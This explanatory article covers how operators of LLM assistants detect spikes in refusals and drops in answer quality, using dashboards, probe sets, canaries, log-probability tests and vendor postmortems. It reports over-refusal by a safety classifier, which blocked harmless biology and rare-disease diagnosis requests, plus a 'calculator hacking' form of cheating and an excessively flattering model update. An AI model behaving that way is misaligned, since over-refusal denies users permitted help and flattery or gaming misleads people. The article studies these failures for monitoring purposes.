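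Anthropic then spent several weeks narrowing what the classifier blocks. It rewrote the rules for what to block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It produced new training data from these rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. On August 7 it announced that the change had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier.

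The 85% cut in fallbacks is good evidence that the filter interrupts fewer people, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, and it is weak evidence about whether the filter still stops dangerous requests. On that last point, Anthropic said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful biology requests and for dual-use ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

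The change also reached customers at different times. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the new classifier went live on August 6 in Claude's apps and on Anthropic's developer platform, and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. A company that used Fable 5 both directly and through one of these clouds could have seen its biology refusals fall in one place and stay high in the other, even though the model name was the same in both records.

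In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### What a fallback count leaves out

Counting the answers each model wrote is better than counting fallbacks for measuring how long users stay with the weaker model. In Claude's apps, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back. If the third of a student's 20 messages is a biology question that triggers a fallback, the log shows one fallback, but the weaker model may write 18 answers. If the student switches back, the old question is still part of the conversation and can trigger the filter again, so one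 question can cause two fallbacks.

The count doesn't show how good those answers are either. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work, though part of that gap may be due to differences in the kind of task diverted. The fallback model can also change. Biology questions went to Opus 4.8 in June and to the newer Opus 5 in August, so a fallback in August probably gave the user a better answer.

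Some blocked requests never appear in the count. When Fable models block an attempt to extract their private reasoning, no fallback model answers, and if a user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation. The fallback model also has its own filters and may refuse too. People who learn that the assistant won't discuss biology may stop asking, which lowers the count even though the filter hasn't improved.

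The user's message may not contain what triggered the filter, because Anthropic's checks also cover files, search results and the assistant's stored memory of earlier conversations. If the bank added a document about contaminated banknotes to its search index, harmless questions about cash could start to trigger a biology filter, and an engineer who read only the questions would not find the cause.

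### What refusals cost

A refusal may cause a user to give up, but this is hard to measure. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue a conversation whatever the reply, so comparing everyone who got a refusal with everyone who got an answer exaggerates the effect.

Kireyev avoided this problem by comparing refused prompts with near-identical ones that the same model answered. For example, one request for a story based on the film *Encanto* appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. The responses differed by chance, so it is reasonable to compare what the users did next.

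Most prompts don't repeat so exactly, so the main method uses statistical models to estimate how likely a refusal was, given the prompt's content and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. It also estimates how likely the user was to send another message after a refusal and after an answer. It then corrects these estimates using what users did, giving most weight to answered prompts that resemble refused ones.

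The study covers 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Correcting for prompt content changed some estimates substantially. For the open model Koala-13B, it reduced the estimated drop from 21 points to about 3, which could be chance.

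All this assumes that the prompt's content and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. If people with a certain writing style get more refusals and also give up sooner, the refusals would wrongly appear to make them give up. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. In six of the 13 combinations, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. In the others, a weaker factor would be enough.

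The figures don't transfer directly to a bank because they cover only risky prompts in English and the first reply in each conversation. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and several of the models date from 2023. The penalty also depends on the traffic. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample of only risky prompts. An operator can run the analysis on its own logs, since labelling 1,000 conversations costs about $0.30.

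A user who sends another message isn't necessarily satisfied. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations with many persistent users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. An operator that measures success by conversation length could mistake these retries for interest.

### Tracing the cause

After the bank's noon alert, an engineer might restore the old system prompt before knowing whether it was to blame, because this is quick and customers are waiting. If refusals then drop back to 2%, the edit was probably the cause, although a wave of unusual requests could have ended at the same moment. If there is nothing obvious to restore, or restoring it doesn't help, the engineer can go through these steps:

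1. **Check that the rise is real.** Read about 20 of the newly flagged responses. Confirm that the volume is normal and that nobody has changed the detector or the recording software.
2. **Match the time to releases.** List every change to the model, prompt, filter, documents and tools shortly before the rise, including changes by the provider.
3. **Compare versions and slices.** Find out which versions, products, languages and topics account for the extra refusals.
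4. **Hold the traffic mix fixed.** Use the reweighted rate to see how much of the rise remains when the mix of topics is the same as usual.
5. **Rerun a probe set.** Send a fixed list of test prompts to the old and new versions, changing one component at a time.

The list of releases is often incomplete. A gradual release may not reach most users until an hour after its official time, and existing conversations may keep the old prompt for a while. Some changes never get a release marker. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when the Grok assistant on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these and a bad update for the third.

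When comparing slices, the engineer should look for the largest increase rather than the highest rate. After the noon edit, the topics might look like this:

| Topic | Requests per interval | Refusals before | Refusals after | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 500 | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Card disputes | 2,000 | 20 | 110 | 90 |
| Payments and balances | 3,000 | 30 | 130 | 100 |
| Everything else | 4,500 | 50 | 55 | 5 |
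| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

Investments still have by far the highest refusal rate, at 21%, but they contribute only five of the 200 extra refusals. Card disputes, payments and balances contribute 190. The number of requests on each topic is the same as before, so a change in the mix of topics can't have caused the rise. The engineer then reads the new prompt and finds the line "Do not discuss customers' money", which someone added to prevent investment advice.

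Comparing versions can mislead if they serve different people. If the bank gives a new prompt to its business customers first, a higher refusal rate might come from the prompt or from the questions those customers ask. A canary release avoids this by sending a small, randomly chosen share of traffic to the new version.

Okonkwo and colleagues had to search for a cause without access to Anthropic's classifiers. They asked Fable 5 to suggest diagnoses for 1,122 rare-disease cases from the RareBench collection, and it refused 1,115. They then tested possible explanations. Symptoms linked to early death made little difference, since Fable 5 refused 100% of cases with them and 98.6% of cases without. Its refusals did not depend on whether the symptoms described how a disease works or how a patient presents. When they removed the instruction to act as a clinical decision system, Fable 5 still refused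 1,011 of those 1,115 cases. The length of the symptom list didn't seem to matter either, but that comparison included only two cases whose outcome had changed.

The type of disease was the best clue. Refusal rates were 99.7% in a group of mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8% in a group where most of the answered cases were autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original wording, but the group totals match the second test's 1,115 cases and 1,011 refusals, so the rates must come from the reworded prompt. Disease type therefore seems to predict which refusals the rewording could undo, but it explains little about the original refusals, which covered nearly every case. The pattern also had exceptions. Fable 5 answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same group and refused the other. Anthropic could presumably have found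 the cause much faster, because it can see what its classifiers do.

### Patterns and likely causes

Several curves together narrow the search more than the refusal rate alone:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise, but the reweighted rate and the probe set don't | People are asking for different things | Which topics grew |
| Refusals rise, but the number of users with a refusal doesn't | One script or a few persistent users | Refusals per user |
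| Classifier blocks jump in one category, while model-written refusals stay level | A stricter or faulty filter, or a wave of abuse | A sample of blocked requests and the provider's notices |
| Model-written refusals jump at a release marker | A new system prompt or model version | The same prompts on both versions |
| The refusal curve jumps, but newly flagged responses turn out to be ordinary answers | A changed detector | Old responses relabelled with the new detector |
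| Low-confidence answers and "I don't know" replies rise, while prompts become shorter | A retrieval outage | Search errors and the number of documents found |
| Low-confidence answers jump after a change of format, while graded quality stays level | A shift in the scores | A recalibrated cut-off |
| Refusals fall while fallbacks rise | Someone has switched on fallback | Which model wrote the answers |
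| Classifier blocks fall to zero | A broken filter or lost records | A test request that the filter should block |

A retrieval outage is easy to miss because the model still replies. If the bank's document search normally adds 1,500 tokens to a 300-token prompt and then returns nothing, the average prompt shrinks from 1,800 tokens to 300. Some customers get "I don't know" or "I can't find that information", which raises the low-confidence curve and perhaps the refusal curve. Others get a guess based on the model's general knowledge. If those guesses sound confident, the low-confidence curve may rise only a little, so prompt length is the more reliable sign.

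The patterns are starting points for diagnosis, because two faults can produce the same pattern and several faults can occur together. For example, if a provider releases a new model and a new filter on the same day, classifier blocks and model-written refusals may both rise, and the engineer has to treat them as separate problems.

### Probe sets

Since the prompts in a probe set don't change, a change in the results must come from the system, the detector or chance. The operator should run the prompts through the same system prompt, document search and filters as a customer's request, and leave them out of the live refusal rate.

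The small Fable 5 test from June used a simple and effective design. It sent 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 on each of eight subjects, to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8 for comparison:

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
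| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The results on unrelated subjects show that Fable 5 was not refusing everything, and the results from Opus 4.8 show that the questions and the test software worked. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but this could be chance. If both subjects were equally likely to be blocked, all four questions that got through would be in virology about one time in 20. The test ran each question only once, and a classifier can change at any time, so these figures describe only a few days in June.

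A repeated probe set needs fewer prompts than live traffic because the operator can compare each prompt with itself. If 200 prompts run before and after a change, only those with a different outcome matter. Say that 12 go from an answer to a refusal and two go the other way. If nothing had changed, each of these 14 prompts would be as likely to move in one direction as the other. The probability that 12 or more would move towards refusal is

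(91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 0.6%

so the assistant has probably become stricter. The three numbers on top are the ways to choose 12, 13 and 14 prompts out of 14.

The choice of prompts affects what the operator can detect. Questions that the assistant always answers, such as the mathematics ones above, reveal only a very large change. Questions that it always refuses, such as the biology ones, can't show that it has become stricter. Borderline prompts, which it refuses some of the time, show small changes best. The operator should run each of these several times. For the bank, they might include questions about fraud, large cash withdrawals and a dead relative's account. The set should also include requests that the assistant must decline, so that the operator can measure harmful answers as well as false refusals.

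A probe set can miss a fault that affects only questions outside the set. If the probe results stay the same while live refusals rise and the traffic mix looks normal, the engineer can add some of the newly refused requests to the set after removing personal details.

### Detecting a change in the provider's model

A company that rents its model may also want to know whether the provider has changed it. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave several sets of questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. On 100 sensitive questions, the share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. OpenAI had announced these as different versions, so the study measured a known change. Detecting an unannounced change requires repeated testing, which can be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because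 it cost $5 a day.

Their own method costs about $0.14 a year for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices. It sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the software repeats the request and averages the log-probability of each token:

| Possible first token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
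|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.40 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| Hi | −1.30 | −1.10 | 0.20 |
| It | −3.00 | −3.10 | 0.10 |

The test statistic is the average difference, which is 0.15 in this invented example. The software runs a permutation test, as it does for confidence scores. If two of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference of 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.002, and the model has probably changed.

This works because most changes to a model alter nearly all of its weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities even for a meaningless prompt. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models, for example by training them on a few extra conversations or removing some of their weights. The method distinguished altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915. A test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year. A method that compares longer written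 answers scored 0.670 and would cost $146 a year.

The researchers then monitored 189 models from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, but nobody confirmed any of them. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it made changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed smaller changes.

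The method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the services the team could reach returned and which are often unavailable from the newest commercial models. A provider could also recognise the test request and return a stored reply. New hardware can shift the probabilities as well as new training, so the test can't show what has changed or whether refusals are affected.

The log-probability test also can't detect some of the most common causes of a refusal spike. A separate safety classifier doesn't affect the model's probabilities, so the test could not have detected the August change to Fable 5's biology filter. The test prompt, the letter "x", doesn't pass through the bank's system prompt or document search, so the test can't detect changes to those either. If the bank's refusals jump and the log-probabilities shift in the same hour, the provider has probably changed the model or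 its hardware. If only the refusals jump, the engineer should first check the filter, the system prompt and the traffic.

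## How early a fault can be caught

A live dashboard can't catch a fault before the first users notice any harm, despite claims that it can, because it only plots answers that people have already received. In the bank example, the fastest alert went off a little over a minute after the noon edit, when the assistant had already refused about 50 more requests than usual. The alert could only help customers who wrote later. To protect the earlier ones too, the bank would have had to test the edit before making it live.

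Even for later users, a live alert helps only under three conditions:

1. The fault moves a rate that the operator watches.
2. The movement is larger than the noise in the group exposed to the fault.
3. Someone, or some software, stops the fault before it reaches many more users.

Each of these failed in an earlier example. The outdated document on payment disputes produced confident wrong answers, so neither curve moved. The filter that blocked every Icelandic request barely changed the overall rate. The burn-rate rules would have opened a ticket for the noon edit only after 36 hours and 86,400 extra refusals.

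### Testing without users

Shadow traffic is a copy of live requests that the operator sends to a new version while the old version keeps answering users. The software records the new version's answers without showing them to users. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (October 2025) says the company used shadow traffic for over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning. These uses mainly involved predictive models, and Uber was still extending its safety practices to generative AI.

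If the bank had run 10,000 copied requests through the edited prompt, it would have seen about 400 refusals, compared with 200 under the old prompt, and no customer would have lost an answer. The test requires one extra model call per copied request, and the bank again has to disable any tool that moves money. The test can compare only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message responds to the old prompt's answer.

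An operator can also replay old conversations with a new model before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A model judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real traffic after release. OpenAI announced in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, that it had started using the method.

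Replay was good at predicting large changes. In 13 comparisons where the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It also greatly underestimated how often that model would show a type of cheating called calculator hacking, predicting 1.7 of every 100,000 responses when the real figure was 35.2.

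Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the production system. With a perfect copy of production, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the two systems are a serious limit, because a fault in the production servers may not exist on the servers that run the replay. The study didn't forecast refusals, but they should be easier to forecast than most of its categories because they are much more common.

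A company that rents its model can run the same tests when its provider announces a new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies write down how the model is allowed to behave, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails. In exploratory trials on several model versions, the targeted tests found regressions that overall scores missed. If the provider updates the model without notice, the update reaches users before the company can test it, so frequent testing only shortens the time until a fault is found.

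### Releasing to a few users first

If a canary release sends a random 1% of live traffic to the new version of the example assistant, that version produces 100 responses every five minutes. The CUSUM chart described earlier needs about 7,300 responses to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 3%, so the alert takes about six hours, compared with under four minutes on full traffic.

This delay doesn't harm more customers, because the chart needs 7,300 responses to raise an alert in either case, and about 73 of them are extra refusals. The canary reduces the harm done after the alert. If an engineer takes 30 minutes to reverse the change, there will be another 600 extra refusals on full traffic but only six on the canary.

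Automatic rollback removes most of those 30 minutes by having software restore the old version when a measurement crosses a limit. For language models, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests a continuously scored canary of about 10% of traffic, which either expands to all traffic or goes back to the old version. Uber's system also starts with a small share of traffic and monitors prediction quality, but the triggers Uber lists for automatic rollback are error rates, latency and processor load. Most refusals arrive quickly and with a success code, so these triggers would not have reversed the bank's edit.

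The bank could also trigger a rollback based on the difference in refusal rate between the canary and the rest of the traffic. A wave of forbidden requests would then raise both rates and cause no rollback. If the bank deliberately tightens its policy, for example by no longer giving tax advice, it should write the expected rise in refusals into the rule beforehand, or the software will roll back the new policy.

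*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing all canary criteria before the release. It also warns against repeatedly checking a statistical test that is valid only when run once. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its threshold already allows for continuous checking.

A change can be unsafe even if its canary triggers no alert. After one day, the 1% canary has 28,800 responses and a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, which is too large to rule out a rise of 0.1 points. In an older article on software releases, Uber calculated that it needed about 18,000 users to be 90% confident that a measure averaging 0.8 had not worsened by more than 3%.

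The timing of a canary also affects which faults it can catch. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that research on canaries mostly concerns ordinary software, and that there is little formal work on releasing models while traffic is changing. Random assignment protects the comparison from changes that affect both groups, but a canary that runs only at the weekend doesn't test the model on weekday questions.

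*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises trying a new prompt on 5–10% of traffic and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. For the example assistant, that means 144,000 to 576,000 responses. These are far more than the chart needs to detect a rise to 3%, but too few to detect some faults that affect only a small share of requests.

### Faults that touch few requests

Suppose a fault touches 0.8% of requests and raises their refusal rate by ten percentage points, from 2% to 12%. The overall rate rises by

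0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points

from 2% to 2.08%. In a five-minute interval that is 208 refusals instead of 200, and the three-sigma limit is 242.

Even a CUSUM designed for exactly this rise needs about a million responses, which is a little over eight hours of full traffic or nearly five weeks of a 1% canary. The number of responses needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the rise, so a fault that touches half as many requests takes about four times as many responses to detect. The eight-hour figure is also optimistic, because it assumes a baseline accurate to a few hundredths of a point, and daily changes in what people ask can move the rate much more than that.

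The result is very different if all the affected requests go to one group of servers and the operator plots that group separately:

| What the operator watches | Refusal rate | Responses needed | Full traffic | 1% canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 2% to 2.08% | About 1,000,000 | 8 hours | Nearly 5 weeks |
| The affected server pool | 2% to 12% | About 134 | 8 minutes | 14 hours |

Watching 100 pools at once requires a stricter threshold, but this delays detection by only two or three minutes on full traffic. The chart can also detect a fault when some of the pool's requests are unaffected. If an equal number of healthy requests go to the same servers, the pool's refusal rate rises to 7%, and detection takes about 13 minutes.

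Plotting server pools separately helps only if each log record names the pool. Providers can easily add that field, but a company renting the model usually can't see which servers answered. The fault also has to be concentrated in a group that the logs identify. Separate plots won't help if it affects an unusual kind of conversation spread across all the servers.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

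The figure of 0.8% comes from a real fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains that some users of its Claude models had been getting worse answers because of three separate, overlapping faults. The company runs Claude on three types of hardware.

The earliest fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for a new million-token context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

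Some users were affected more than others because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The rates were much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

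On August 25 a wrong setting on one type of hardware began to corrupt some answers. An English reply could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. In a notice from the time, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours after an update to the software that runs the model. The dates match, so this was probably the same fault.

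The remaining fault came from new code for choosing each token, deployed on August 25 or 26 (the report gives both dates). The code used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens, but a bug in the shortcut sometimes discarded the most probable one. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem that had made it necessary. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug.

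Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late August. Complaints then jumped on August 29, and the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic published its first notice on the combined problem, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 9, and in it thanked users whose detailed reports had helped isolate the bugs.

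Anthropic already used canary groups, benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks. According to the company, its evaluations were too noisy, and they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

The report doesn't explain why the canaries missed the faults, but dilution is a plausible reason for the routing fault. If the fault had raised refusals by ten points on the requests it touched, a service with the example assistant's traffic would have had a refusal rate of 2.08% for more than three weeks, then 3.6% at the worst hour. The bank's 3% rule would have gone off only then. A canary for the original release might also have ended weeks before the traffic change made the fault 20 times as common.

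Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also planned better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It describes three changes to the software around the model. The changes did not affect the model interface that other companies use.

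| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions after an hour's pause | March 26 | April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| New word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Worse coding |

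Anthropic chose lower effort because long waits made the program appear frozen. It knew the answers would be slightly less capable, but its tests had shown only a small loss on most tasks. It changed its mind after customers said they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks.

The deletion bug passed code reviews by people and software, automated tests, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid the bug in most of the sessions engineers tested. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

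Under the word limits, Claude was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final response. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. While investigating complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. The company removed the limits in its next release.

In each case, users' reports led to the fix. Anthropic credited people who had used the feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Some users also examined their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit showed that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing straight away. The official account doesn't confirm all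 of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms fit the three causes. An operator could track this pattern live by plotting the share of edits that Claude makes without first reading the file.

Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make Claude less capable.

### Which curves could have moved

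Anthropic has published no refusal or confidence series for either period, so nobody outside the company can check whether a dashboard would have caught these faults. What follows is inference from how each fault worked:

| Fault | Signal most likely to move | Refusal or confidence curves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Short requests arriving at long-context servers | Might move for that server pool |
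| Stray characters and broken code | Answers in a script the user didn't write in; code that doesn't run | Confidence could look normal |
| Best token discarded | Probability of the chosen token | Low-confidence share could rise |
| Lower reasoning effort | Amount of reasoning per answer | No clear reason to move |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | Cache misses in resumed sessions | No clear reason to move |
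| Word limits | Graded code quality | No clear reason to move |

A confidence curve is most likely to reveal a fault that discards the model's most probable token. Suppose the model gives "Within" a probability of 0.90 and "You" 0.10. If the software discards "Within" and writes "You", the log-probability of the written token is −2.303 instead of −0.105. An operator that records the probabilities before the faulty step could see the average log-probability fall, although the bug may have been too rare to noticeably change the average across all traffic.

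The stray characters could have had the opposite effect, because the fault sometimes gave a high probability to a token that rarely belongs in the text, and a score calculated from that probability would have indicated high confidence. A simple count of Thai characters in replies to English questions would have been much more useful. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

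The best signal of the deletion bug was an operational metric, cache misses. Deleting the reasoning stopped the system from reusing stored work from the previous turn. The repeated cache misses probably explain why some users reached their usage limits faster. Plotting cache misses for sessions resumed after an hour would have separated the affected group from everyone else.

None of the six faults gives an obvious reason for refusals to rise. The same is true of the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it made the assistant excessively flattering. Willison (2025) discusses OpenAI's account of what it missed before launching the update. An assistant that agrees with everything may refuse less and sound more certain, so the curves for refusals and low-confidence answers could both look better.

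OpenAI's coding tool Codex provides a closer comparison with Anthropic's cases. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that public complaints grew in autumn 2025 while the company's main product measurements showed no problem. Engineers then linked each piece of feedback to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, and tested every hardware type. They removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. They also found a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. No single large fault explained the complaints. Some of the change seemed to come from longer conversations in which Codex repeatedly replaced the history with a summary, which made it less accurate.

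User reports therefore revealed problems that the dashboards had missed, but they are also a noisy live signal, and each one comes only after someone has had a bad answer. In all three investigations, the reports became most useful once engineers could connect them with a particular change, server or session.

### How many failures are silent

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tried to count how often monitoring misses a failure. The August 2026 paper classes an incident as silent if no alert fired and people found it through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Of 36 incidents with verifiable public sources, 19 were silent, or 53%. (The full set has 50 incidents, but Bajaj rightly left the other 14 out of this figure because they were composites based on anonymous company cases.)

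| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Evaluation | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |

The contrast between infrastructure and the other types fits the rest of the evidence, since a crashed server produces errors that ordinary monitoring can count. The overall 53% is much less reliable. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could be from about 37% to 68%. Bajaj was also the only person who judged whether each incident was silent. A second engineer independently classified 20 of the incidents and agreed every time, but only on the type of failure.

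The sample is skewed toward failures that did serious harm, because those are mostly what its sources cover: court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, company reports and the press. A fault that an operator caught in a canary would rarely appear there, so the silent share of all faults could be much lower than 53%. It could also be higher, because failures that nobody has noticed are missing too.

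Some of the cases also have little bearing on monitoring an assistant. One is the Post Office scandal in Britain, where a faulty accounting system led to the prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Another is a New York lawyer who submitted court cases invented by ChatGPT. The missing safeguard in that case was the lawyer checking the citations, and it is hard to see what alert OpenAI could have set to catch them.

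### Evidence that monitoring works

The best evidence for automatic alerts comes from Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a large Microsoft service for running AI models. In 115 of them (74%), automatic checks raised an alert before any customer reported the problem.

Ordinary monitoring can detect most of these incidents. In 74% of them, the main symptom was a server error (code 500). Only about five involved invalid output caused by a wrong setting. Some problems on services with little traffic took longer to detect. An alert that comes before the first complaint can still come after many customers have had an error.

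An older study of Microsoft's incident records, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), found more gaps in monitoring. It covered June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Of the incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms for generative AI services, compared with 3.8% for other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since then.

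In that study, 14.5% of the serious incidents involved bad output from a system that was otherwise running normally. Most were a fall in answer quality, but 3.8% were faults in the content filter, which either let harmful text through or blocked valid requests. Filter faults are where a refusal curve should work best, because the fault directly changes the number the curve shows. (The broad biology filter on Claude Fable 5 would have been just as visible, although Anthropic had chosen it deliberately.)

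Public status notices show how quickly operators can fix a visible fault. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) records an incident in May that was fully resolved 57 minutes after the first notice. In March 2026 a shortage of model capacity at OpenAI raised error rates for about half an hour. By contrast, Anthropic's six quality faults lasted from four days to more than a month. Two outages are too few to prove a general rule, but we would expect this difference in duration if monitoring raises alerts for errors but not for worse answers.

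Some quality faults end sooner. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote that a fault introduced on January 26, 2026 was gone by January 28, and that the team reversed the change as soon as it found the problem. Thariq didn't say in the message whether an alert or a user found it.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 evaluations of a language-model application over four weeks. In the first two, only 50% of answers had supporting evidence, below the 56% threshold for rejecting a build, so the system blocked the release before any user saw those answers. But this was a test of citations before deployment, so it doesn't show that live monitoring would have caught the fault.

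Uber reports that it now detects regressions within hours, where they once lasted for days. It gives no counts, and its account covers a range of tests and checks on many kinds of model. None of these reports describes a case in which a live refusal or confidence curve first revealed a fault. This is weaker evidence against such curves than it seems, because a company has little reason to publish a fault that it stopped after 73 extra refusals.

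Acting on an alert can take much longer than raising it. A quarter of the May 2025 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied lasted more than about 49 hours before engineers brought them under control. If the example assistant's refusal rate stayed at 3% for 49 hours, it would refuse about 58,800 more requests than usual. Raising the alert in four minutes instead of an hour would prevent none of those refusals unless the repair also started sooner.
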